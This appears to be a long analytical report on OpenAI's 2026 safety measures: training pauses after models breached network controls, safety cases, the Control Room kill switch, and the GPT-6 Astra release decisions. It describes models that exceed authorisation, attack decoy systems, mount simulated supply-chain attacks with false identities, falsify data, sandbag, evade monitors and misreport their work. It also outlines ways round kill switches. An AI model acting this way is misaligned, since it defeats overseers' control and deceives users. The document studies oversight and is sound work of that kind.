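The nearest thing to published evidence is an experiment that OpenAI reported in the same post, mainly to support releasing Astra. OpenAI planted decoy targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after the decoys in 56% of tests when run without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. The difference is large, and the test is directly relevant to what went wrong in July. But it took place in a simulation, and a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is in one.

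### The September breach

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training reached an outside chatbot in the breach mentioned in the first section. According to Business Today, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection had previously taken days.

OpenAI had published a rule for such cases in August, but staff still took two and a half hours to stop the run. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". If the September alert was of this kind, the run should have stopped within about 45 minutes of the breach.

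OpenAI's response was broader than in the summer. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the pause also covered inference with tools, "defined broadly". The pause did not cover less capable models.

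Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet. Its account doesn't identify who approved the restart or any test that the new arrangement had to pass. Still, the cutoff is a real change. In August OpenAI had promised layers of network control, so that breaking through one would not be enough to reach the internet, but a configuration error then let a model through. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that frontier training should have no live internet access at all. It is easier to check that a cluster has no connection than that every permitted connection is safe.

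OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet from inside the system, or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This could find gaps before a model in training does, but that depends on the attacking models trying as hard as they can and being at least as good at finding them as the model in training.

### A safety case before training continues

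On 28 September, while the second pause was still in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. This would reverse the usual default, under which a run continues unless there is a reason to stop it.

The technical part of the case has three subjects, which The Indian Express describes in some detail:

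- Alignment training. A model that scores well by cheating on a task learns to cheat, so people and AI agents search the training tasks for ones that reward it, and repair them. Graders penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. Automated graders don't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that earned points for its reasoning could learn to write whatever looked good to a monitor. Staff also track whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block progress.
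- Containment. Staff strengthen both the sandbox, the closed environment in which a model works, and the research systems around it. They attack these systems using saved versions of the model from frontier runs, after first analysing whether this is safe, and they test every service that the model could touch during training. They keep records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter.
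- Monitoring. The system should catch nearly every known kind of misbehaviour, and priority alerts go to a person on call within a fixed time limit. If nobody acknowledges the alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

The automatic pause would probably not have helped on 20 September, because a reviewer looked at that alert within minutes and the time limit would never have run out. The delay came afterwards, when people were aware of the problem but didn't know what to do. OpenAI's August rule addresses that situation better, but it relies on staff to stop the run. OpenAI has since built an emergency stop called the Control Room (described in the next section).

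According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, another guideline is that a developer should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models. Otherwise, the model could still influence the company's next one after being shut down.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI approves a training run. Once the safety case is finished, another staff member writes a dissent report, checking the argument for weaknesses and independently assessing the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to a group of senior leaders that includes the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

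The training team presumably writes the case, since it has to answer the dissent. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. That could make them careful, but it could also make them reluctant to admit that a case they signed has failed, which is when the brake is needed. If a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the guidelines call for an immediate plan to pause every affected run.

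The individual veto is the biggest improvement on the 2025 framework, which let the leadership reject the advisory group's recommendation. The head of safety's veto alone would now be enough. The weakness is that everyone with a veto works for the company, and at least two of the three posts include responsibility for the research that a veto would delay. It's also unclear what would happen if a chief executive wanted to override a veto.

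Nobody outside OpenAI has to agree. In 卜's account, the Safety and Security Committee can see the case and auditors get enough access to check its claims, but neither has a veto. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so it has some independence from the people who run the training. In November OpenAI also signed agreements with outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring on the largest RL run. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI describing this first round of work as "complementing our safety cases". An assessor's report could embarrass the company into stopping, but that is a weaker check than the power to withhold approval.

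After a serious case of misalignment, researchers are to look for the cause by repeating parts of the training with particular elements changed or removed. Staff receive regular updates and can apply to see the original records. OpenAI would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends.

The guidelines cover only RL, as The Indian Express notes, and OpenAI described them as still being put into practice. The post of 18 November divides the rest of a model's life after pretraining into research in sandboxed environments, internal deployment to OpenAI's staff, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage, to check whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it can't yet be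 confident of the model's alignment. Alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more once the model has wider access.

The November post is less firm about who approves these moves. It says OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so a model could advance without the advisory group seeing the decision. The post also doesn't extend the individual vetoes from September to the later stages.

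### Whether the argument can bear the weight

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity" that appears at each new level of AI capability. Engineers certifying an aircraft can draw on decades of data about how metals and engines fail, but a developer training a more capable model than any before it only has data about weaker models, and the new one may fail in ways they did not.

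This caveat also weakens the case for restarting in August. OpenAI had used smaller-scale training to judge whether the largest run was safe. If new kinds of behaviour appear as models become more capable, good results at small scale are only limited evidence about the large run. They are still some evidence, since bad results would have been a strong reason to wait.

Monitoring has a similar problem. Much of it depends on reading a model's reasoning, and OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology publication InfoCom. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says he investigated why monitors became less able to follow the reasoning of Astra-class models. A safety case that relies on monitoring therefore needs evidence that monitoring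 still works on the model in question. OpenAI says it evaluates this during training and before deployment.

Safety engineering specialists have a more basic complaint about how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that work on frontier AI has borrowed the name without much of the method. British regulators' version of the safety case dates from the nuclear industry in 1965. In older industries, engineers work on a safety case from the design of a system until its retirement, and use it to identify hazards and change the design. AI researchers mostly argue at the end that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong with it. The paper compares this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development and not merely because they didn't crash in tests.

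Researchers recommend safety cases for AI because they have worked in other safety-critical industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI developers don't carry over the methods that made safety cases work there, that success is no longer a reason to expect them to work for AI. This criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues. Their 2024 proposal covered decisions to develop a system as well as to deploy it, though Feakins and colleagues think it treated the earlier stages too briefly.

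OpenAI's guidelines do fairly well on this point. They require an argument during training, they cover how staff build the training tasks, and a new flaw can reopen the case. But they start at RL, after pretraining has shaped much of what the model can do. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a safety case by stage, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. If OpenAI reviewed each stage separately, it could approve every one without anyone examining how they affect one another.

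They also warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has similarly argued that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both have a point, and which of them describes OpenAI's practice will depend on how freely staff can argue against a safety case.

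The dissent report is a good remedy for paper safety if its author can be blunt. Around the time training resumed, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company, the three warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust", and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but even if OpenAI is right about the reasons, an employee asked to write the next dissent report may now be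 more cautious.

### Pausing after the damage

Both pauses began after a model had already escaped, which is a serious objection to calling them successful brakes. The objection is stronger for the July pause, because executives had rejected a warning about monitoring because of a release schedule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety work, told The New York Times that the company seemed to have had "very bad security" and sloppy training practices, though he said other AI companies were not much better. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

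In its defence, OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the August work, and says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt it competitively. It says it accepted this without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic said in August that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). No regulator appears to have ordered either halt.

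The cost of the pauses is good evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but weaker evidence that the pauses worked, because a model got past the new network controls less than a month after the largest run restarted.

The objection is also less convincing for what came after July. The finding about Astra delayed some work because of what the model might be able to do, before it had harmed anyone. In September, OpenAI halted work on all its most capable models for 11 days after a breach that, as far as is known, involved only limited internet access and contact with a chatbot. A careful company should treat a small breach as a warning of a larger one.

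The pauses were voluntary, but this is a more doubtful point in their favour. OpenAI also decided when it had done enough to resume, and in August it got that judgement at least partly wrong. The September guidelines would improve on this if a senior leader used the veto on a run before anything had gone wrong.

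## OpenAI's Control Room: an emergency stop for running models

A veto can keep a training run from starting, but there is no time to convene a group of senior leaders once a running model misbehaves. On 9 November 2026, seven weeks after the September breach, OpenAI announced an emergency stop for such cases. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can cut off that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The service covers RL, evaluations and large data-processing jobs. OpenAI had installed it across its research infrastructure before the announcement.

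### How the stop works

The code for a research job, which researchers write, sets the tasks and calls on a model when it needs one. A separate piece of software, the inference engine, runs the model on specialized chips and returns its output. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, one job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. Switching off an engine would therefore interrupt unrelated work, and might leave the suspect job running on another engine. Control Room tracks the job instead. ETV Bharat gives the sequence:

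1. When a researcher starts a job, its code registers with Control Room and receives a unique identifier. If the model will act as an agent, the job must have an approved safety case.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, its code sends a request to an inference engine with the identifier attached.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to run. If it does, the model produces its output and the engine sends it back.
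4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends an order to Control Room, which marks that identifier as stopped.
5. The job's code can keep running and sending requests, but the engines refuse them, whichever model they are for.

If requests for output are refused, an agent can't choose its next action, and an RL run stalls because it has no new attempts to score. Refusing requests wouldn't halt pretraining, because the model learns from existing data rather than from its own output. But a model in pretraining isn't using tools, so there is less need to stop it within seconds.

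### Why the check sits in the inference engine

If OpenAI had put the stop in each job's code, it would have had to rely on every team to include the stop and keep it working. Many researchers and teams write that code, and they change it often. A single bug could have left a job running after someone had ordered it to halt.

Far fewer pieces of software handle inference, and OpenAI manages them centrally. All research inference has to pass through them, so a check there works even when the job's own code is broken.

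The obvious way around the check is to run a model on an engine that doesn't use it, because the stop system can't block requests that never reach it. Diario TI reports that OpenAI continually searches for such cases, using both AI agents and ordinary programs.

Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes OpenAI's approach to a failure of Control Room itself as "fail-closed", meaning that the engines refuse every request while the service is unavailable. According to The Insider, this applies whether the cause is a fault or an attack. It was already active for research on frontier models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

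Failing closed seems clearly right for an emergency stop, because otherwise an attacker, or a model with enough hacking ability, could escape the stop by crashing the service. But one outage can idle all of OpenAI's frontier research, which may tempt a team with a deadline to look for a way around the check. Failing closed also helps if staff can see that something is wrong but don't know which job is responsible, since they could in principle stop everything by taking Control Room offline.

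But failing closed doesn't help if an attacker leaves the service running and makes it approve a job it should refuse, or alters an engine so it skips the check. Such an attack is plausible, since CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the agents in the July incident exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure.

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in 2025 that a kill switch "has to be built into the hardware", according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. He argued that safety measures in software depend on the hardware being secure and on people being able to turn it off. He added that he wasn't claiming OpenAI couldn't turn the hardware off. Control Room's check is in software, so his concern still applies.

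### The 35 seconds

The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent answers for reuse. OpenAI put it between the engines and the full authorization check because the engines handle so many requests. If an engine has just received permission for a job, that permission can stay in the cache briefly after someone orders the job to stop. OpenAI says the delay is at most 35 seconds, so many stops should be quicker, and it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

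This figure comes from OpenAI. CIOL points out that OpenAI hasn't published independent results on how the system performs under different conditions. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they don't include the time spent deciding to give it. In September, staff weren't sure whether to stop the run, and a faster switch wouldn't have helped them decide.

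### Who can order a stop

OpenAI runs another AI model as a monitor alongside every frontier RL run. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* says that the monitor may stop a job itself, depending on the details and severity of the problem. This could have prevented the confusion in September if OpenAI had set the system to treat that breach as severe enough. Diario TI notes that OpenAI cites the breach as an example of what its monitor can detect, but doesn't explicitly connect Control Room with the failure to stop that run.

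People can also order a stop. ETV Bharat refers to "a person" and CIOL to "a researcher", but neither specifies which employees have the authority. The 35-second limit means little if the engineer on call has to find a manager first.

It's also unclear who can lift a stop. OpenAI says the system can stop or pause a job, which suggests that some jobs can resume. Because jobs are linked to safety cases, OpenAI could require someone to approve a revised case before a job restarts. But the link alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will reopen the case after an emergency stop.

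None of these accounts mentions a regulator or other outside body that can use the switch. The "AI Kill Switch" bill in the United States was still a proposal in August.

### An hour to stop an agent

In August, before announcing Control Room, OpenAI set time limits for alerts that people have to judge. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to rule out a real violation. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

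The teams don't have to prove that a violation took place. Remaining doubt is a reason to stop, which is the right approach to a possible break-in. However, OpenAI's wording leaves some room for discretion and is less firm than TechSpot's report that activity "must be paused".

These limits and Control Room's maximum delay together allow 30 minutes to alert, 30 minutes to judge and 35 seconds to stop, a total of 60 minutes and 35 seconds. The table shows how much agents could do in that time at an assumed rate of ten actions a minute each, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. An action might be running a command or opening a web page. The larger group has 700 agents, about as many as METR counted in the July attack.

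| Stage | Time allowed | Actions by one agent | Actions by 700 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 minutes | 300 | 210,000 |
| Judgement | 30 minutes | 300 | 210,000 |
| Stop | 35 seconds | About 6 | About 4,100 |
| Total | 60 minutes 35 seconds | About 606 | About 424,000 |

The stop itself takes 35 seconds, about 1% of the time. Making it instant would prevent about 4,100 of the group's 424,000 actions. If the monitoring system ordered the stop as soon as it raised the alert, that would prevent 210,000 more. Speeding up the decision would therefore prevent far more actions than speeding up the stop, although automatic stops would sometimes interrupt harmless work.

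Most of these actions might be harmless or repetitive, but repetition is part of the danger when a model keeps trying after it fails. OpenAI found that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while its long-running model could keep trying until it found a weakness.

An agent can also misbehave for longer than the hour, because the first 30 minutes start only once monitoring has detected the activity. According to the company's figures in Business Today, detection took up to 15 minutes in September and about 30 minutes in the replay of the July incident. If the first alert had triggered an automatic stop, the September run would have ended within about 16 minutes of the breach.

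Control Room stops jobs by their identifiers, so a group of agents can also be harder to stop than a single one. One order is enough for 700 agents in the same job, but if they are spread over several jobs, someone has to work out which jobs are involved and stop each one. The agents in July had set up unauthorized ways to communicate, so staff can't assume that a problem in one job stays there.

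### What the stop does not reach

Control Room doesn't cover OpenAI's public services. Raj reports that the infrastructure serving customers is more centralized than the research side, and that OpenAI already has separate systems for taking down a released model. Stopping a research job therefore doesn't cut off customers, and an emergency involving a released model calls for those separate systems. Raj gives no maximum stopping time for them.

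Control Room also can't stop a copy of a model held elsewhere. If thieves ran stolen weights on their own computers, nothing would make their engines check with OpenAI before producing output. The searches for unregistered inference can't help with machines that OpenAI doesn't control.

Even inside OpenAI, cutting off a model's output may not stop everything the model started. The job's code can keep running, and a program the model has already launched could continue until staff shut down its environment, if it needs no further instructions from the model. An emergency procedure should include that shutdown, especially after a suspected break-in.

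Stopping a model also can't undo harm already done, and NDTV notes that Control Room doesn't prevent a model from attempting something risky.

Preventing the first harmful action requires a check before each action. OpenAI recommends such checks to customers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. It advises them to compare every proposed tool use with the agent's permissions, deny anything unauthorized, and hold ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them. It also advises them to block actions when the review system is unavailable.

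This is safer than waiting for an alert, but it is hard to apply to large research jobs. At the assumed rate, 700 agents would propose 7,000 actions a minute. People could review only a small share of them, so software would have to decide which actions needed human attention.

### A stop for business agents

Other companies have also built kill switches, including Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, according to The Indian Express. Openlayer sells a product with a similar design, a gateway for businesses' requests to AI models. Openlayer advertises that customers can disable a compromised or over-budget key, the credential a program uses to access a model, in less than a minute. If the claim is accurate, that is roughly as fast as Control Room.

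Both designs put the control at a central point, so nobody has to change every program that uses a model. But Openlayer's gateway covers only the traffic a customer sends through it. If an employee connects an agent directly to a model provider, disabling a key at the gateway will have no effect on that agent. OpenAI can enforce its check more widely because it runs the inference engines itself.

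Openlayer's gateway also has to keep a customer's applications working, so it can switch automatically to another provider when one becomes unavailable. But if a provider took its model down because an agent was misusing it, the gateway might connect the same agent to a different model. The customer would need to disable the agent's key as well.

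## Two OpenAI release decisions: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Deciding whether to release a model is separate from using an emergency stop on one that is already running. OpenAI made two notable release decisions in September 2026. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra even though it was the first model it had rated Critical for hacking ability, but it limited who could use that ability. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest in tests and more inclined to exceed what users had authorized. OpenAI withheld the model because of these faults, although its policy has no capability threshold for either.

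### The chain of decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release. The OpenAI text of April 2025 sets out four steps:

1. Evaluation staff run automated tests, each with a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. They submit the results in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the evidence that safeguards would prevent it.
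2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as an attack on the model by human experts. It then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of release.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.
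4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

The advisory group has little power of its own. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which the framework says has no ability to "filibuster". The board's power to reverse a decision is much stronger, but the framework doesn't require leadership to wait for the board before a release.

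The group also depends on the staff who do the testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Less than three months earlier, when it published a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company does not appear to have published a rewritten version since August, so the 2025 text probably governed both September decisions.

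OpenAI said in that text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, and the example safeguards in the appendix go only as far as High. OpenAI therefore had to work out what a Critical model needed when Astra might already be one.

### From a possible Critical rating to a confirmed one

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

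OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later. Its evidence included Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this test, Astra got its own code to run much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

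OpenAI's experts then led tests of Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra prepared a web page that, when opened, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. It was less reliable on other hard tasks, scoring 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

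This evidence is impressive but doesn't clearly meet the definition. The first route to a Critical rating requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's post describes only a few targets. The framework lets OpenAI weigh the evidence as a whole, and the company used that discretion to choose the stricter rating. That seems right, given what the model did to the browser.

It is less clear that OpenAI followed the framework's rule that development of a Critical model must stop until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, because it delayed only parts of Astra's development. However, OpenAI had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, and it had applied its new monitoring to all of Astra's tool use from 7 August. OpenAI also writes the specification and decides when it is complete, so the halt could be very long or very short.

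### The safeguards and the restricted access

OpenAI designed the safeguards to guard against both people using Astra to attack others and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody asked for. The second danger exists inside the company too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies of the model, in addition to the expanded monitoring. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and at first they could use it only for restricted purposes.

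For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests and added classifiers to catch those that got through. These limits block more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. Another monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools. If that monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be asked to review the action. For customers who use Astra through their own software, the task stops instead.

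Most customers could therefore use only some of Astra's abilities. The launch version helped with defensive work, such as reviewing code for security, but blocked the writing of exploits. OpenAI initially gave the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for people who defend computer systems.

Restricting an ability in this way is a partial brake. It lets defenders find flaws before attackers do, and OpenAI can later widen or withdraw access. But it is weaker than restricting the whole model to a short list of customers. If refusals and classifiers are what block the dangerous ability, a member of the public who gets past them can use an ability reserved for testers.

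OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks related to hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. The improvement is large, though some of it may come from the choice of prompts. In a similar set of tests, OpenAI used prompts designed to break earlier models, and says their lower scores were to be expected. Half the prompts in that set came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training, which makes Astra's own result more convincing.

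Refusals couldn't be the only safeguard, because at a refusal rate of 91.5%, 8.5% of attempts still succeed. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. At Sol's refusal rate, the probability would be over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the classifiers and account monitoring should stop many of the attackers whom the model fails to refuse.

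Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, measured the effect of repeated attempts directly. It hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read while working, using 1,810 attacks. Given 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time and against Sol 27% of the time. (That the first figure matches the jailbreak result is a coincidence.)

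### What zero attempts can show

The refusal tests concern malicious users. To assess the risk that Astra might attack something on its own initiative, OpenAI relied partly on the decoy experiment described in the section on its training pauses. Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Breaking into a decoy was about as hard as an easier ExploitGym task. But Astra solved the assigned task only 1.3% of the time, so it had plenty of reason to look for a shortcut.

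Zero is the best possible result, but the true rate could still be above zero. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

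| Runs with no misbehaviour | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% |

OpenAI also reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of the decoy runs, which gives a rough idea of the experiment's size. A rate that rounds to 0.2% needs at least 400 runs, because even one case in fewer runs would be more than 0.25%. If OpenAI's count of zero attacks on the decoys covers all of those runs, the true attack rate is probably below 0.75%.

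Results from Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, show how a small test can miss a rare fault. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had given Astra only 100 runs, there would have been an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo also ran 20,000 tests with a prompt that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. This puts the upper bound on its falsification rate at 0.015% for that version of the task.

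These bounds apply only to situations like the ones in the test. OpenAI makes the same point about its decoy experiment, which used only two planted services. More runs of the same test would lower the bound but wouldn't show what Astra does in a different situation.

### What the outside testers could not establish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra in a different situation and got a much worse result. It simulated difficult hacking evaluations in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the task had failed. Astra sometimes attempted supply-chain attacks, trying to put malicious code into software that other people rely on. It invented identities to deceive developers and made useful contributions to win their trust. Other AI models simulated all the responses Astra received, so nobody was harmed.

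Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. But Astra often reasoned about what was in scope and then went beyond it. It asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

AISI later gave higher figures, which may count a different set of runs. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. These figures appear to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. But Astra is also better at hacking, so part of the difference may be that it completed attacks Sol would have failed at. The system card's summary of AISI's findings gives no figure for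 Sol.

AISI could not establish whether Astra would do the same in a real environment. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. The results are much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated. AISI was not willing to assume this, because models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. It was running further experiments to find out.

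Apollo saw mostly good behaviour from Astra, but many of the samples included a remark that it was being tested. The share was 50.6% at Astra's highest reasoning setting and 41.1% at the next setting down, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo also had only three days for its tests. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

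Test recognition therefore weakens both the reassuring results and the alarming ones. A model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being graded, or badly because it treats the target as fake. Repeating the test can make up for a small sample, but it doesn't help if the model recognizes the test every time.

OpenAI's best answer was to test the models on ordinary work instead of invented dilemmas. It took 54,218 past tasks its staff had given to coding agents, had Astra and Sol each redo the last step, and used a monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model did so, Astra still did better, but this doesn't exclude tasks where a model suspected a test without saying so.

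### Why OpenAI released Astra anyway

The hardest evidence for OpenAI to explain was its own finding that Astra is more difficult to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When told to, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. It could also do harder tasks without written reasoning, which leaves a monitor with only its actions to check.

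OpenAI gave two main reasons for going ahead. The first is that most of the evasion happened when testers told Astra to evade, and OpenAI had found no sign of it hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The second is that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In one test, when a second model blocked one of its commands, Astra never tried to get around that model, while Sol tried in 5% of runs. In another test, Astra looked for a way past a warning or barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection against a model causing harm by itself, and monitoring as an additional layer.

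The argument is reasonable, and customers would use Astra with safeguards that were switched off in many of these tests. But OpenAI measured alignment partly with tests that Astra may have recognized as tests, and partly by reading reasoning that Astra had become better at controlling. The comparison with Sol also can't show whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's standard. A model can be better behaved than its predecessor and still be more dangerous if it can do much more damage when it misbehaves.

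Astra already had the highest rating for hacking, so deliberately underperforming on those tests would have brought it no benefit. But the framework also has thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that improves itself, and low scores in those areas are harder to trust if a model can underperform on purpose without detection. The framework calls for OpenAI either to use test methods that overcome this problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

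Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasize that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI did not name the person who approved the release in its two posts announcing the rating and the release. Under the framework, this would have been the chief executive or a designee.

### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October. On 28 September, 25 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Researchers at OpenAI had raised concerns during internal testing.

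Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two areas where the model was worse than Astra. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this might be unsafe. In The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, Jain says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

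The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is finished. This improvement may be related to the faults. Persistence helps an agent get past a bug, but it is dangerous when the agent also pushes ahead without the user's permission. Jain acknowledged that the balance is difficult, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

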